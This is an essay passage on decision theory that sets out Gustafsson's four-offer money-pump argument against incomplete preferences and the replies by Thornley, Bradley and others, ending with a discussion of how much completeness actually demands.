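The main argument for completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences can cost her money. This is a money-pump argument, like the usual defence of transitivity. Someone with circular preferences who foresaw the whole series of swaps would refuse one of them, but Gustafsson constructs other schemes that work even on people who plan ahead.

Somebody who can't rank an apple and an orange is harder to exploit. She might trade her apple for an orange, and then the orange for an apple plus a $1 fee. But she might also keep the orange, so an exploiter can't count on the money. Gustafsson therefore proposes a sequence of four offers. Suppose small fees don't help her rank the fruits, and that she owns an apple and knows the whole sequence in advance. Each offer comes only if she refuses the one before:

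| Offer | If she accepts | What might follow if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple, pays $1 | Apple for $2, or a free orange |
| 2 | Apple, pays $2 | A free orange |
| 3 | Orange, free | Orange for $1, or her apple for free |
| 4 | Orange, pays $1 | Her apple for free |

She works backwards from the fourth offer, where either choice is permissible. At the third, refusing might leave her paying $1 for the orange she could now have for free, and can't lead to anything she prefers to a free orange, so she would accept. At the second, either choice is again permissible. Refusing the first might therefore leave her paying $2 for the apple, and can't lead to anything she prefers to paying $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept her apple for free by refusing all four offers.

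The money-pump argument assumes that the apple's owner should avoid a path that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off, and that only the options still open to her should affect her choice. Defenders of incomplete preferences usually reject the second assumption. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, stresses that conclusions from money pumps aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, Thornley answers that an agent can refuse anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The apple's owner would not pay $1 for an orange after refusing a free one, or pay $2 for her apple after refusing to pay $1, so she can refuse every offer safely.

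According to a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, an agent that follows this rule has to think ahead but still can't be represented as maximising utility. Seamus Bradley likewise argues in *Pick the Sugar* that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

Gustafsson objects that an option she has already refused is a sunk cost and shouldn't influence her. That is a good reason not to let the past override a preference, but she has no preference here. Both choices at the fourth offer are permissible, and remembering the third only helps her pick one. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity, so the person who would refuse any risk of torture for an ice cream isn't clearly open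 to exploitation either.

Gustafsson also argues that completeness requires less than it seems to. A calculator can find the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. Similarly, a person need only be disposed to rank any two options when she compares them. This answers the worry that nobody could hold so many preferences in her head, but it doesn't help somebody who has compared law and philosophy for years and still has no ranking.
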